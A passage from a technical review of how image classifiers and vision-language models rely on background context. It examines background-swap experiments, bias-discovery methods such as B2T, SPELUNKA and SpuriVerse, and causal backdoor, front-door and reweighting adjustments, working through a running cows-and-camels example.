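The background gap slightly understates the effect of a wrong background, because a random background comes from the object's own category one time in nine. When Xiao and colleagues always used a background from a different category, the second network's gap grew from 14.3 to 18.7 points. The control can also hide some reliance on context, because a desert lizard on a pond turtle's background still counts as a reptile on a reptile's background.

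They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5 percent of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's category. This figure measures how easily someone could fool the network on purpose, and is a poor guide to how often it fails on ordinary photographs.

Background-only images have artefacts of their own. A network trained only on objects against plain black classified about 23 percent of them correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing, apparently because it could use the size of the filled-in area as a clue to the missing object. Xiao and colleagues avoided filling the hole with a generative model because the model might have learned that a gap on a flower usually contains an insect, and would add one.

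Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, did use a generative model to remove objects, with a person checking each result. They wanted to know how recognition changes as object and background become less related. They pasted objects from 918 ImageNet categories onto 260 backgrounds, which gave 953,862 images, and tested 35 networks, all from 2023 or earlier. To measure how related two categories are, they used the list of numbers $u_i$ that a classifier stores for each category $i$. The distance between categories $i$ and $j$ is

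$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert},$$

which they rescaled and averaged over ten classifiers.

All 35 networks became less accurate as the pasted object's category grew more distant from the background's original category, losing about 9 to 19 points between the nearest and farthest categories. Every image in this comparison is a composite, so the damage from editing should be similar for near and far categories. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 properties of the pasted objects, including size, position and outline, and found that none had a correlation above 0.027 with distance. After they adjusted for placement, size and the average difficulty of each background and cut-out, the average fall was still 9.9 points, down from 14.5. They could not rule out that some pairs look more artificial than others, for instance because the object and background are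 lit from different directions.

Their definition of distance makes a decline in accuracy almost inevitable once a network relies on backgrounds at all. A classifier scores category $i$ by how well the image's features line up with $u_i$, so a lake background that pushes the features towards "pelican" also raises the scores of categories whose $u_i$ is similar to the pelican's. The decline also appeared with distances from three networks that had learned without labels, but distances based on word meanings produced different curves. Accuracy rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, more often rooms and streets than natural scenes. The experiment is good evidence that backgrounds influence these networks, but weaker evidence that recognition gets steadily harder as a scene gets stranger in the everyday sense.

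Bersch and colleagues also examined the internals of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information from them. In some of its errors, many patches indicated the correct object even though the final answer was wrong, and the correct category was nearly always among the network's top five. But most of the decline came from images in which few patches indicated the object.

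CLIP is sensitive to swapped backgrounds too. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports its accuracy on Waterbirds, where the same cut-out birds appear on both backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3 percent of waterbirds on water and 70.1 percent on land, and 99.1 percent of landbirds on land and 90.5 percent on water. These results are for OpenAI's released model, which presumably learned this dependence from web photographs and captions.

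A gentler edit keeps the background but adds random noise to it. In an example from *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), this lowered accuracy on loggerhead turtle photographs from 97 to 23 percent for ResNet-50 and from 85 to 31 percent for a CLIP model. However, the noise is itself unfamiliar and may also disrupt how a network processes the turtle. Adding equally strong noise to the turtle would help separate this disruption from the network's reliance on the background.

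### New camera sites and unedited photographs

Tests with unedited photographs avoid editing artefacts but give up control over the object. In the main experiment of *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery and colleagues trained networks on photographs from some wildlife-camera sites and tested them on photographs from others. The cameras stay in one place and take a picture when an animal passes, so no photographer chooses the scene and the background at each site hardly changes. Xiao and colleagues cite the result as a demonstration that accuracy falls significantly when the test backgrounds differ from the training backgrounds.

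Evaluating a model on images from new camera sites is the right test for an ecologist who plans to install more cameras. It is less useful for identifying which context feature the model relies on, because a new site changes the vegetation, the light, the usual distance to the animal and the mix of species all at once. A drop in performance could come from a camera that takes darker pictures. The test can also miss a feature that all the sites share, such as a water trough in front of every camera.

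Wang and colleagues published the CounterAnimal dataset in 2024 to test CLIP models on real photographs of animals against common and less common backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model in the original comparison did more than 5 points worse on the less common backgrounds. It also reports that separating the animals from their backgrounds before classification still left two of the models with gaps of around 10 and 6 points. Background alone therefore can't explain those gaps. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the frame and confusion between similar species.

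These findings are evidence against background as the explanation, but only partial evidence against context, because viewpoint and size in the frame are context features too. A photographer who meets a bear in a meadow may stand farther away than one who meets a bear on ice, and a model could depend on that distance. Confusion between similar species is a separate problem from context bias, but a collection of unedited photographs can easily mix the two if one background happens to have more of the hard-to-identify animals.

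Another way to use existing photographs is to sort those in each category by how strongly a suspected feature appears, then compare accuracy at the two ends. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) did this for 89 models. The accuracy gaps varied greatly between categories, but models tended to have large gaps in the same categories, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. The models may have learned the same associations from similar training images, or the photographs without the feature may be harder to classify in some categories for reasons that affect every model.

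### Keywords from captions

All these tests require someone to suspect a context feature first. A search method has to propose one. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, start from a model's mistakes. Their method, B2T, runs a captioning program on the misclassified images of each category and extracts the common keywords. It then uses CLIP to check whether a keyword $a$ fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones:

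$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, \text{wrong}) - \text{sim}(a, \text{correct}),$$

where sim is the average similarity between the word and the images. A word such as "bird", which fits both sets equally well, scores about zero.

On Waterbirds, B2T returned "forest" and "bamboo" for misclassified waterbirds. On ImageNet, it returned "flower" for ants that a network labelled as bees. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from countries with different incomes, it returned "cave" for wardrobes, because wardrobes in poorer homes often stand in dark rooms.

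B2T draws its keywords from a model's mistakes without changing the images, so a keyword only suggests a possible cause. For example, a model may misclassify ants on flowers because they are smaller in the frame than ants on bare ground, not because of the flowers. Wrong labels can also produce misleading keywords. Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet often labels bees as flies, so a network that correctly answers "bee" is marked wrong. They report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the model's accuracy on images that match the keyword. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both numbers measure how CLIP's similarities differ between the same correctly and incorrectly classified images.

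B2T misses a context feature when relying on it causes few mistakes in the available photographs. In the running example, a model that used only the ground would misclassify all 25 cows on sand, and "sand" or "beach" would probably top the list. If all 500 cows stood on grass, the model would make no mistakes on cows and B2T would have no captions to work with, even though the dependence on grass would be at its worst. B2T also can't find anything the captioning program leaves out, which probably includes camera height and other aspects of framing.

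Some models have no correct answers to compare with. A search engine built on CLIP, for example, ranks images by how well they fit a query, and nobody has recorded the right ranking. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for context features in such rankings. They caption every image in a collection, extract the objects and descriptions from the captions, and compare how often each appears among the top-ranked images and in the whole collection:

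$$\Delta_{\text{obs}} = p_{\text{top}} - p_{\text{all}}.$$

When one model searched a collection of faces for "person", the share of Asian women in its top results was 18.7 percentage points higher than in the whole collection. In a second collection, 14 of 15 such differences had the same sign as in the first, so they are less likely to come from peculiarities of one set of photographs.

Captioning programs make mistakes, and Parent and colleagues prove that these need not reverse the result. If the program mentions a feature in a fraction $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a fraction $\beta$ of those that don't, then on average

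$$\Delta_{\text{obs}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.8 and $\beta$ = 0.05, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 15 but keeps its sign. The proof assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for the top-ranked images as for the rest, which may not hold. Suppose 30 percent of the images in both sets show a beach. If the captioning program mentions 90 percent of the beaches in the top-ranked images, where they are prominent, but only 60 percent in the collection as a whole, the measured difference is 9 points when the true difference is zero.

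The most convincing experiment in *SPELUNKA* intervened on the images. Parent and colleagues turned a random half of the television photographs in Dollar Street grey and asked a CLIP model for "expensive" ones. None of the top 20 results was grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries. Because the grey photographs were chosen at random, the greyness itself must have lowered their rank. In normal use, features aren't randomly assigned, so when smiling faces rank high for "good", the cause may be the smile or the studio lighting that tends to come with it.

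The method can also flag legitimate evidence. Necklaces might be overrepresented among the top results for "jewelry" because they are typical jewelry. Parent and colleagues leave people to decide which flagged features are legitimate. And because the method compares the top results with the whole collection, a feature that appears in nearly every photograph can hardly be overrepresented. If 95 percent of the cow photographs show grass, the largest possible difference for grass is 5 percentage points, which is the threshold for reporting it.

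*From What to How* (2025) instead searches inside CLIP for components that contribute unusually strongly to confident predictions of a category. A person then inspects what each component responds to. This method found more than 220 failure cases, but many were unrelated to context. Some came from ambiguous words, such as "crane" for the bird and the machine, and others from writing in the image. CLIP was more robust to spurious visual features than simple classifiers were, and larger versions did better.

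### Questions about pictures

Vision-language models answer questions about images, so the number of possible context features grows with the number of possible questions. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 kinds of spurious correlation, starting from mistakes made by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, and the umbrella could mislead a model into saying it is raining.

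GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrong. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of these mistakes a spurious feature could explain, and it picked 1,717. Human reviewers kept 194 of those. For each one, the researchers used an image generator to make ten scenes with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 questions for which accuracy was at least 30 percentage points lower with the feature for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

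Of the search methods here, SpuriVerse comes closest to the experiment we want, because its last step adds or removes the suspected feature. However, the generator draws a new scene each time, so the person under the umbrella also changes. The 30-point rule is also lenient, because with ten images of each kind it requires a difference of only three answers. If a feature had no effect and a model was right 60 percent of the time, chance would produce such a difference for about one question in eight. With three models to choose from, this rises to one in three if their mistakes are independent. Since 64 percent of the questions passed, many of the features must be real, but some of the 124 are probably false alarms.

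The table gives the accuracy of five of the 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested.

| Model | Original photographs (%) | Generated images with the feature (%) | Ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35 | 42 | 78 |
| o4-mini | 34 | 50 | 84 |
| o3 | 32 | 50 | 85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26 | 41 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 47 | 82 |
| Guessing | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The best score on the original photographs was 35.0 percent, lower than guessing would achieve. Every question in the first column is there because GPT-4o got it wrong, so each one has a tempting wrong answer, and other models tend to choose the same ones. The score therefore doesn't measure how often context misleads a model in ordinary use. The generated images are a fairer test because nobody selected them individually for difficulty, though the questions behind them still had to pass the 30-point rule.

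Some of the 124 features are not context features because they involve errors about the object itself, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person. Object co-occurrence, which is much closer to the example of cows and grass, makes up 33.1 percent of the features.

When Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features before answering, its accuracy on the generated images rose from 42.9 to 58.1 percent, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 2 points. Fine-tuning two open models on the generated images raised their scores much more.

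SpuriVerse misses any feature that did not cause GPT-4o to make a mistake, and any that GPT-4o did not identify as the cause of its mistake. It can't find cases where a model relied on context but still answered correctly. For example, a model that always answers "rainy" when a photograph contains an umbrella will be right on most photographs of umbrellas, and none of the photographs it gets right can enter the collection.

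In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) had an image generator draw scenes that break common expectations, such as a wooden boat in a bathroom, rather than relying on past mistakes. They asked six questions about each image and counted it as a success only if the model answered all six correctly. GPT-4.1, the best of eight models, succeeded on 86.1 percent of ordinary images but 60.0 percent of the strange ones, compared with 96.0 percent of the strange ones for people. On images with an object in an unlikely place, GPT-4.1 succeeded 62.3 percent of the time.

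The newest models in these two tests, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all date from April 2025, so the scores may not hold for the models of late 2026. Differences in the questions also account for part of the 26-point gap. For the ordinary images, Lin and colleagues replaced the questions about strangeness with questions about what things are for. When they replaced the images with random noise, the models still correctly answered about 95 percent of the ordinary set's common-sense questions. Asking the same six questions about a boat in a bathroom and the same boat in a harbour would give a cleaner comparison.

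## Backdoor adjustment

Backdoor adjustment is the standard way to remove the effect of a measured confounder, as averaging over the weather did in the ice cream example. Around 2020, computer vision researchers began building versions of it into neural networks, hoping the networks would predict as if every object had appeared in every context.

### The formula and its conditions

Suppose $z$ is a confounder of $x$ and $y$. The ordinary conditional probability is an average over the values of $z$:

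$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z \mid x).$$

Confounding enters through the last factor, because observing $x$ tells us something about $z$. If somebody sets $x$ instead, the arrow from $z$ to $x$ disappears from the causal diagram. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, write $P_m$ for probabilities in this modified diagram and use three facts about them. Setting $x$ doesn't change how common each value of $z$ is, so $P_m(z) = P(z)$. It doesn't change how $y$ responds to $x$ and $z$, so $P_m(y \mid x, z) = P(y \mid x, z)$. And $z$ no longer depends on $x$, so $P_m(z \mid x) = P_m(z)$. Therefore

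$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P_m(y \mid x, z)\, P_m(z \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z).$$

Of the high-sales days, 80 percent were hot, compared with 50 percent of all days. For high-sales days, the first formula therefore gives a crime rate of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44 percent, and the second gives 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 35 percent.

The formula gives the right answer only under certain conditions. First, $z$ must block every backdoor path from $x$ to $y$. If tourists raise both ice cream sales and crime, adjusting for the weather alone does not remove the confounding they cause. Second, $z$ must not be an effect of $x$. Adjusting for a variable through which $x$ affects $y$ removes part of the effect, and adjusting for a common effect of $x$ and $y$ creates an association between them, as hospital admission did for the two diseases.

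The remaining condition, positivity, requires every value of $x$ that we want to compare to occur with every value of $z$. If ice cream had never sold well on a cool day, the records would contain no crime rate for cool days with high sales, and the sum would lack a term. Image collections often have such gaps. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, point out that a photograph of a fish in the sky would be hard to find.

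Positivity fails completely if $x$ is a whole photograph, because the photograph already shows the ground. A photograph of a camel on grass can't also have sand as its ground, so we can't estimate $P(y \mid x, \text{sand})$ for it from the data. To use the formula on the cows and camels, we have to let $x$ be something narrower, such as the animal's shape.

### Averaging over grass and sand

On grass, an animal with the shape that is nine times as likely for a camel as for a cow is a camel with probability 0.321. On sand, 427.5 camels and 2.5 cows have that shape on average, so the probability there is 0.994. Both grounds are equally common, so

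$$P(\text{camel} \mid do(\text{shape})) = \frac{0.321 + 0.994}{2} = 0.66.$$

The answer is now "camel" on either ground. A model that followed these adjusted probabilities would be right on 90 percent of sightings in the balanced world, compared with only 50 percent for the best predictor for the dataset. The adjustment ranks the labels correctly but doesn't give the probability of 0.90 that a model fitted to balanced data would. This is because the formula changes how much weight each ground gets but leaves each ground's odds of 19 to 1 inside $P(y \mid x, z)$.

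Even the ranking depends on $P(z)$. Suppose photographers like pastures, so 80 percent of the photographs show grass, while the odds on each ground stay at 19 to 1. The adjusted probability is then 0.8 × 0.321 + 0.2 × 0.994 = 0.46, and the answer changes to "cow". If half of the sightings in the world are on grass, the right weight is 0.5, but nobody can learn that share from the selected photographs. The version of the formula that Bareinboim and colleagues derived for selected data therefore takes $P(z)$ from outside the dataset.

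### The confounder dictionary

Wang, Huang and colleagues built VC R-CNN, a network that learns numerical descriptions of objects. Other programs use these descriptions to caption photographs or answer questions about them. The network trains on COCO, whose annotators drew labelled boxes around objects of 80 categories. Given one object $x$, such as a toilet, it has to predict the category of another object $y$ in the same photograph, such as a person.

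Before training any network, Wang and colleagues applied the adjustment formula to counts of COCO labels. Adjusting for the other objects raised the probability of a person given a toilet and lowered the probability of a sink given a hair dryer. Their explanation is that sinks and toothbrushes surround most toilets in COCO, whereas $P(z)$ gives more weight to chairs and handbags, which often appear with people. They had to leave out every category that never appears with a toilet, so positivity failed for some of COCO's 80 categories.

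The network version starts with what they call a confounder dictionary. An object detector turns every labelled object into a list of numbers, and the average list for each category becomes one of 80 fixed entries, $z_1$ to $z_{80}$. The frequency of each category in the dataset stands in for $P(z)$. The network then scores the possible categories of $y$ with

$$f_y(x, z) = W_1 x + W_2\, g_y(z),$$

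where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are adjustable weights and $g_y(z)$ is a version of the dictionary entry. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Following the formula exactly would mean computing these probabilities once for each entry and then averaging them. To save time, VC R-CNN averages the scores first:

$$\sum_z P(z)\,\text{softmax}\big(f_y(x,z)\big) \;\approx\; \text{softmax}\Big(W_1 x + W_2 \sum_z P(z)\, g_y(z)\Big).$$

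This shortcut is the normalised weighted geometric mean, and it can differ a lot from the exact average. For the camel, it averages the log-odds on the two grounds, which are $\ln 9 - \ln 19$ on grass and $\ln 9 + \ln 19$ on sand. The $\ln 19$ terms cancel, leaving a probability of 0.90. The approximation therefore happens to give the balanced-data answer here, while the exact formula does not. If 80 percent of the photographs show grass, the approximation no longer gives that answer and falls to 0.61.

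That calculation also assumes that the model has learned $P(y \mid x, z)$ from animals paired with their own backgrounds. VC R-CNN doesn't learn from such pairs, because it uses the average during training too. If the average is the same for every photograph, the second term is constant. It can make some categories more likely in every photograph, but it can't correct for the context of a particular object.

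To avoid this, VC R-CNN multiplies each entry by an attention weight, a number that the network calculates for each example from the appearance of $y$, the object whose category it has to predict. In the formula, however, $P(z)$ depends on neither $x$ nor $y$. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) openly make the same choice in *Causal-LLaVA*, where they condition the average on the network's current state to keep it from "collapsing to a static vector". But weights that depend on the input resemble $P(z \mid x)$, the factor that adjustment is meant to replace.

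### Other dictionaries

*Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the idea to outline objects when the training images have only category labels. The usual approach trains a classifier and looks at which pixels influenced it. If most horses in the dataset carry riders, the "horse" region spreads onto the person. The paper's method, CONTA, trains a classifier, turns its influential regions into rough outlines, trains a second network on those, and averages the resulting outlines within each category. These averages form the dictionary. A weighted mixture of them goes back into the classifier as an extra input, and the cycle repeats. Zhang and colleagues give every entry the same $P(z)$ to go beyond the dataset's statistics, but an equal factor doesn't change the proportions of the mixture, so attention alone determines them.

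In *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a dictionary of scenes for programs that guess how a person in a photograph feels. They covered the person, passed the rest of the image through a network trained to recognise places, and sorted the results into as many as 256 clusters. Each cluster's average is a dictionary entry, and the cluster's share of the images is $P(z)$. This dictionary is closer to textbook backdoor adjustment than a list of object categories is, because each background belongs to exactly one cluster.

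LLaVA, the question-answering model built on CLIP, may describe chairs around a table that stands alone. Causal-LLaVA addresses this error. Hu and colleagues averaged LLaVA's internal representations of each object category and stored the averages in two dictionaries, one for images and one for text. They added modules that use these dictionaries where LLaVA converts image codes into input for the language model and in the language model's last layer.

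The table gives one main result for each method, with the most informative control.

| Method | Measure | Original model | Control | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC R-CNN | Similarity of captions to human ones (CIDEr-D) | 128.4 | 128.6 (same training task, no adjustment) | 131.6 |
| CONTA | Overlap with true outlines (%) | 64.3 | 64.0 (each image's own outlines as extra input) | 66.1 |
| Scene dictionary | Mean average precision over 26 emotions (%) | 27.93 | 26.56 (dictionary of random numbers) | 30.88 |
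| Causal-LLaVA | Captions naming an absent object (%) | 33.0 | None of equal size | 30.9 |

The controls make it unlikely that the first three methods gain only from having more parameters. With a dictionary of random numbers, VC R-CNN's caption score also fell, to 127.5, so the dictionary's contents clearly matter. But the network may not be using them for causal adjustment, since a summary of what each category looks like could help for other reasons.

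Removing the attention weights is a more telling test, because it leaves only $P(z)$, as in the formula. VC R-CNN then scored 128.9, 0.3 above the version without adjustment. On questions about images, it answered 67.2 percent correctly, compared with 67.4 percent without adjustment and 67.7 percent for the full method. Almost all of the benefit therefore depends on the attention weights, which are not part of the formula.

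The results for the scene dictionary follow a different pattern but are no easier to explain causally. Without attention, it still scored 30.05, keeping 2.1 points of the full module's 2.95-point gain. Yet according to Yang and colleagues' equation, this version adds the same vector for every photograph. Average precision depends only on how the photographs rank within each emotion, so a constant shift should not change it. The extra layer that comes with the module, or its effect on training, seems a likelier source of the gain. *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective*, the longer study by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), reports the same pattern for a stronger network, which scored 35.28 without the module, 38.53 with the module but no attention, and 39.13 with the full module.

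The gains are also uneven. For the weaker network, precision on "anticipation" rose from 57 to 94 percent, which accounts for nearly half of the average improvement over all 26 emotions. Precision fell for ten emotions, including fear (from 15.7 to 9.0) and surprise (from 22.4 to 13.1). Yang and colleagues attribute such losses to "over-intervention" on emotions with few examples and little confounding. They may be right, but they give no independent measure of confounding for each emotion that could have predicted which emotions would lose precision.

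A more basic problem is that higher scores on the captioning and emotion tests can't show that a network relies less on context, though they are welcome for other reasons. These tests draw their training and test images from the same collections, where context helps, so a method that removed that influence should lower the score or at best leave it unchanged.

Counting objects that captions mention but the images don't contain is a better test, since a model that relies on co-occurrence will tend to add objects that usually appear with those in the image. With the captioning model in the table, 8.8 percent of captions named an absent object when VC R-CNN used adjustment and 10.4 percent when it didn't. Features from a network that had never been trained to predict co-occurring objects gave 9.5 percent, so part of the improvement from adjustment only undoes harm caused by that training.

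Causal-LLaVA was evaluated on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in an image. In the random version, the absent objects are arbitrary, while in the adversarial version they are ones that often accompany the objects present. If the modules removed co-occurrence bias, scores should improve most on the adversarial questions. All three models improved least on those questions, by 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3 points, compared with 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 on the random ones. The share of captions containing imaginary objects also fell less for the newer LLaVA 1.5, from 52.1 to 51.4 percent. For the older LLaVA models, Hu and colleagues doubled the batch size and halved the learning rate in the first stage of training the modified version, so those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the modules.

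### Splitting the data by context

Another way to approximate the formula is to divide the training images into groups by context and look for a classifier that works in all of them. Wang and colleagues, whose method is CaaM, treat each split $t$ as one value of the confounder:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_t P(y \mid x, t)\, P(t).$$

Within a split of grass photographs, grass no longer distinguishes cows from camels, so the classifier has to use other features. But if a category is missing from a context, an analyst has to merge contexts to include every category in every split, and the merged splits may differ in more than background. In one of CaaM's examples, all the birds photographed in the sky have their wings spread. Splitting by sky therefore also splits by whether the wings are spread, and the classifier learns to ignore wings along with the sky.

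Wang and colleagues describe this as adjusting for a mediator, a step on the causal path from image to label. If $s$ is the context and $m$ is a mediator such as the wings, a correct adjustment averages over $P(m \mid x)$. A split that mixes context and mediator averages over $P(m \mid x, s)$ instead, which removes some of the useful evidence.

CaaM aims to find better splits without context labels. For each image it computes two complementary attention maps, so that a region with a weight of 0.8 in one has 0.2 in the other. One map is meant to cover the object and the other the context. Training alternates between two steps. The first fits both maps and penalises the object map if its best classifier varies between splits, a penalty taken from the invariance methods. The second redraws the splits so that the context map's classifier varies as much as possible between them. After several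 rounds, the object map has been trained on many different splits, and birds with spread wings should have appeared in all of them.

Wang and colleagues report that networks with CaaM do significantly better on images whose contexts differ from those in training. But when a dataset has no context labels, CaaM has to infer which map holds the object from which features keep a stable link with the class label. This fails if the context's link with the label is just as stable. For example, if all 500 cows stood on grass and all 500 camels on sand, no way of splitting the photographs would separate the animal from the ground.

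### Objects, scenes and the direction of the arrow

Adjusting for the dictionaries' entries assumes that they are confounders, but objects in a photograph are more often effects of the scene. A bathroom contains a toilet and a sink because somebody fitted it out as a bathroom, not because the sink caused the toilet. The confounder is therefore the room, and the sink is a proxy for it.

Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection to VC R-CNN. They agree that some confounders are unobserved, but reply that objects can be treated as their "partially observed children". A toaster and a refrigerator, for instance, can indicate a kitchen. How well this works depends on how reliably the objects indicate the confounder. In the two-region world, where region alone links animal and ground, suppose that a fence appears in 80 percent of the photographs from region A and 20 percent of those from region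 B, whatever the animal and ground. Cows make up 95 percent of the animals on grass. Adjusting for region would correctly reduce this to 50 percent, since the ground has no effect on the animal. Adjusting for the fence reduces it only to 93 percent.

Many weak clues together could identify the region almost perfectly. But VC R-CNN's sum takes one category at a time, and the categories don't divide the photographs into separate strata, because one photograph can show a sink, a towel and a person. Wang and colleagues also worried that some entries might be colliders. They used another network to estimate whether each entry was an effect of the objects, then dropped the examples with the highest scores. The caption score was 131.6 with this filter and 131.5 without it, which they take as a sign that the filter's estimates are rough.

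They also write that both causal directions between toilet and person can be meaningful, but the diagrams behind the backdoor formula cannot contain both arrows. The direction matters even more for an ordinary classifier. If the label causes the image, changing the pixels doesn't change the animal, so $P(y \mid do(x))$ is just $P(y)$. For the camel-like shape, that is 0.5, the same as for any other shape. Adjusting for the ground can't produce this answer, because the arrow from animal to image is a backdoor path that has no variable on it to adjust for.

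Zhang and colleagues reply in a footnote that labels cause images only in simple cases such as the ten handwritten digits. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, hold that the pixels cause annotators to choose a label. But if annotators go only by what they see, context can affect the label only through the pixels. Then there is no backdoor path, $P(y \mid do(x))$ equals $P(y \mid x)$, and no adjustment is needed.

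The vision papers have something to adjust for only if context affects $y$ by a route other than the image. CaaM's diagram includes an arrow from context to $y$ on the grounds that a model inevitably uses contextual cues. But this treats $y$ as the model's prediction, and a trained model's prediction depends only on the image it receives, so context can't affect it by any other route.

The diagram is most plausible for emotion recognition, provided that $x$ is the person's appearance and not the whole photograph. An annotator labeling a blurred figure in a park may well choose "happy" because of the park, so the scene can affect the recorded label. Yang and colleagues give this as one source of bias, and another is that happy people are easier to photograph in pleasant places. Adjusting for the scene would then estimate how annotators would label the same figure, averaged over all scenes.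 But the test labels come from annotators who saw the scene, so a successful adjustment should make the model's predictions match those labels less often.

### Resampling with a measured confounder

Little and Badawy (2020), in *Causal bootstrapping*, avoid the problem of direction by making the label the cause. They ask what images we would see if somebody set the label independently of a measured confounder $u$:

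$$P(x \mid do(y)) = \sum_u P(x \mid y, u)\, P(u).$$

This is the backdoor formula with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. Instead of changing the network, the method draws a new training set from the old one, with replacement. For each label $y$, it draws image $i$ from the images with that label, with a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{P(y \mid u_i)}.$$

For the cows and camels, let $u$ be the ground. If regions cause the confounding, the ground lies on the only backdoor path from animal to image, so recording it is enough. A cow on grass gets a weight of 1/0.95 and a cow on sand 1/0.05. The 475 cows on grass then have a total weight of 500, and so do the 25 on sand. After weighting, both cows and camels are split evenly between the two grounds, and a model trained on this set gives the camel-like shape its probability of 0.90. This procedure averages the images over the grounds before training, whereas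 the dictionary methods try to average the predictions.

Little and Badawy tested this on images of the digits 2 and 6 whose brightness depended on the digit. A standard classifier was right on 96 percent of new images with the same link between brightness and digit, and on 58 percent of images without it. After resampling, the figures were 97 and 93 percent. They also tried to detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings made in three experiments that differed in laboratory, language and number of recordings. Resampling raised accuracy on unconfounded data from 57 to 69 percent and lowered it on confounded data from 90 to 73 percent. We would expect a model that stops using a misleading clue to lose accuracy on data from the original source. The dictionary papers' main results show no such loss.

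The method requires knowing the causal diagram and recording the confounder for every image. It can't create missing combinations either, so if the original dataset has no cows on sand, the resampled set won't have any. Estimating $P(y \mid u)$ becomes unreliable if $u$ has many dimensions, as a full description of a scene would. Little and Badawy also warn that the resampled set repeats images. If copies of the same image end up in both training and test sets, a network that memorises them can appear better than it is. The weights belong to a wider family of balancing weights, which can be useful without a causal interpretation.

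### Front-door adjustment

When nobody has measured the confounder, front-door adjustment can sometimes replace the backdoor formula. It requires a mediator $m$ that carries the whole effect of $x$ on $y$. Nothing may confound $x$ and $m$, and $x$ has to block every backdoor path from $m$ to $y$. Then

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid m, x')\, P(x').$$

The inner sum is a backdoor adjustment for the effect of $m$ on $y$, with $x$ as the adjustment variable. The outer sum combines this effect with the effect of $x$ on $m$. Little and Badawy ran a simulation on digits with such a mediator between label and image, and raised accuracy on unconfounded images from 52 to 86 percent without using the confounder.

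Real photographs rarely have a suitable mediator. For the cows and camels, the mediator would have to be a recorded quantity through which the animal affects every relevant pixel, and neither the region nor the photographer could influence it. The animal's outline is unsuitable because it changes with pose and distance, which can both depend on the region.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning*, use the network's own internal features, $m = h(x)$, as the mediator. They argue that this choice meets the front-door criterion. Because the image determines the features, $P(m \mid x)$ is 1 and the outer sum disappears. The inner sum then requires the probability of a label given one image's features and another image's pixels. That combination can occur only if the two images have identical features, so positivity fails again. The features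 also can't have influenced an annotator's label, because the network did not yet exist when the annotator chose the label.

In practice, Li and colleagues replace the missing probability with a procedure. They adjust the network slightly to fit a sample of other training images, then train it to classify the current image correctly after that adjustment. They note that this closely resembles MAML, an established method for training networks to adapt quickly to new tasks. They report better results than earlier methods on standard tests with unfamiliar kinds of images. The procedure may well help there, but the front-door formula doesn't explain why.

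## Reweighting and resampling

If we know how likely each kind of scene was to enter a dataset, we can undo the selection by giving some photographs more influence on training than others. Let $s(y,a)$ be the chance of inclusion for a scene with label $y$ and context feature $a$. Each photograph of that kind of scene then stands for $1/s(y,a)$ sightings. In the balanced world, matching scenes had a 19 percent chance of inclusion and mismatched scenes 1 percent, so a photograph of a cow on grass stands for 5.26 sightings and one of a cow on sand for 100. The 475 photographs of cows on grass add up to the 2,500 sightings they were selected from, and the 25 photographs of cows on sand also add up to their original 2,500.

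### Balancing weights

Hardly anyone knows the inclusion rates that these inverse-probability weights require. The usual substitute needs only the dataset. We choose weights that make label and context independent without changing how common each label and each context is. A group that makes up a share $P(y,a)$ of the images should then count as a share $P(y)P(a)$, so its weight is

$$w(y,a) = \frac{P(y)\,P(a)}{P(y,a)}.$$

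For the cows and camels, the weights are 0.25/0.475 = 0.526 for matching images and 0.25/0.025 = 10 for mismatched ones. The formula also equals $P(y)/P(y \mid a)$, which is the weight used in causal bootstrapping.

In the balanced world, the balancing weights equal the inverse-probability weights divided by ten, because selection produced the whole association. The two sets of weights are no longer proportional when part of the association is real. If the association had an odds ratio of 19 in the world and selection multiplied it by another 19, inverse-probability weights would leave the original 19, while balancing weights would remove the whole association. Neither method can correct for images that are unrepresentative of their own group. If people photograph cows on beaches only from far away, weighting those images more heavily increases the influence of distant cows but adds no close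 views.

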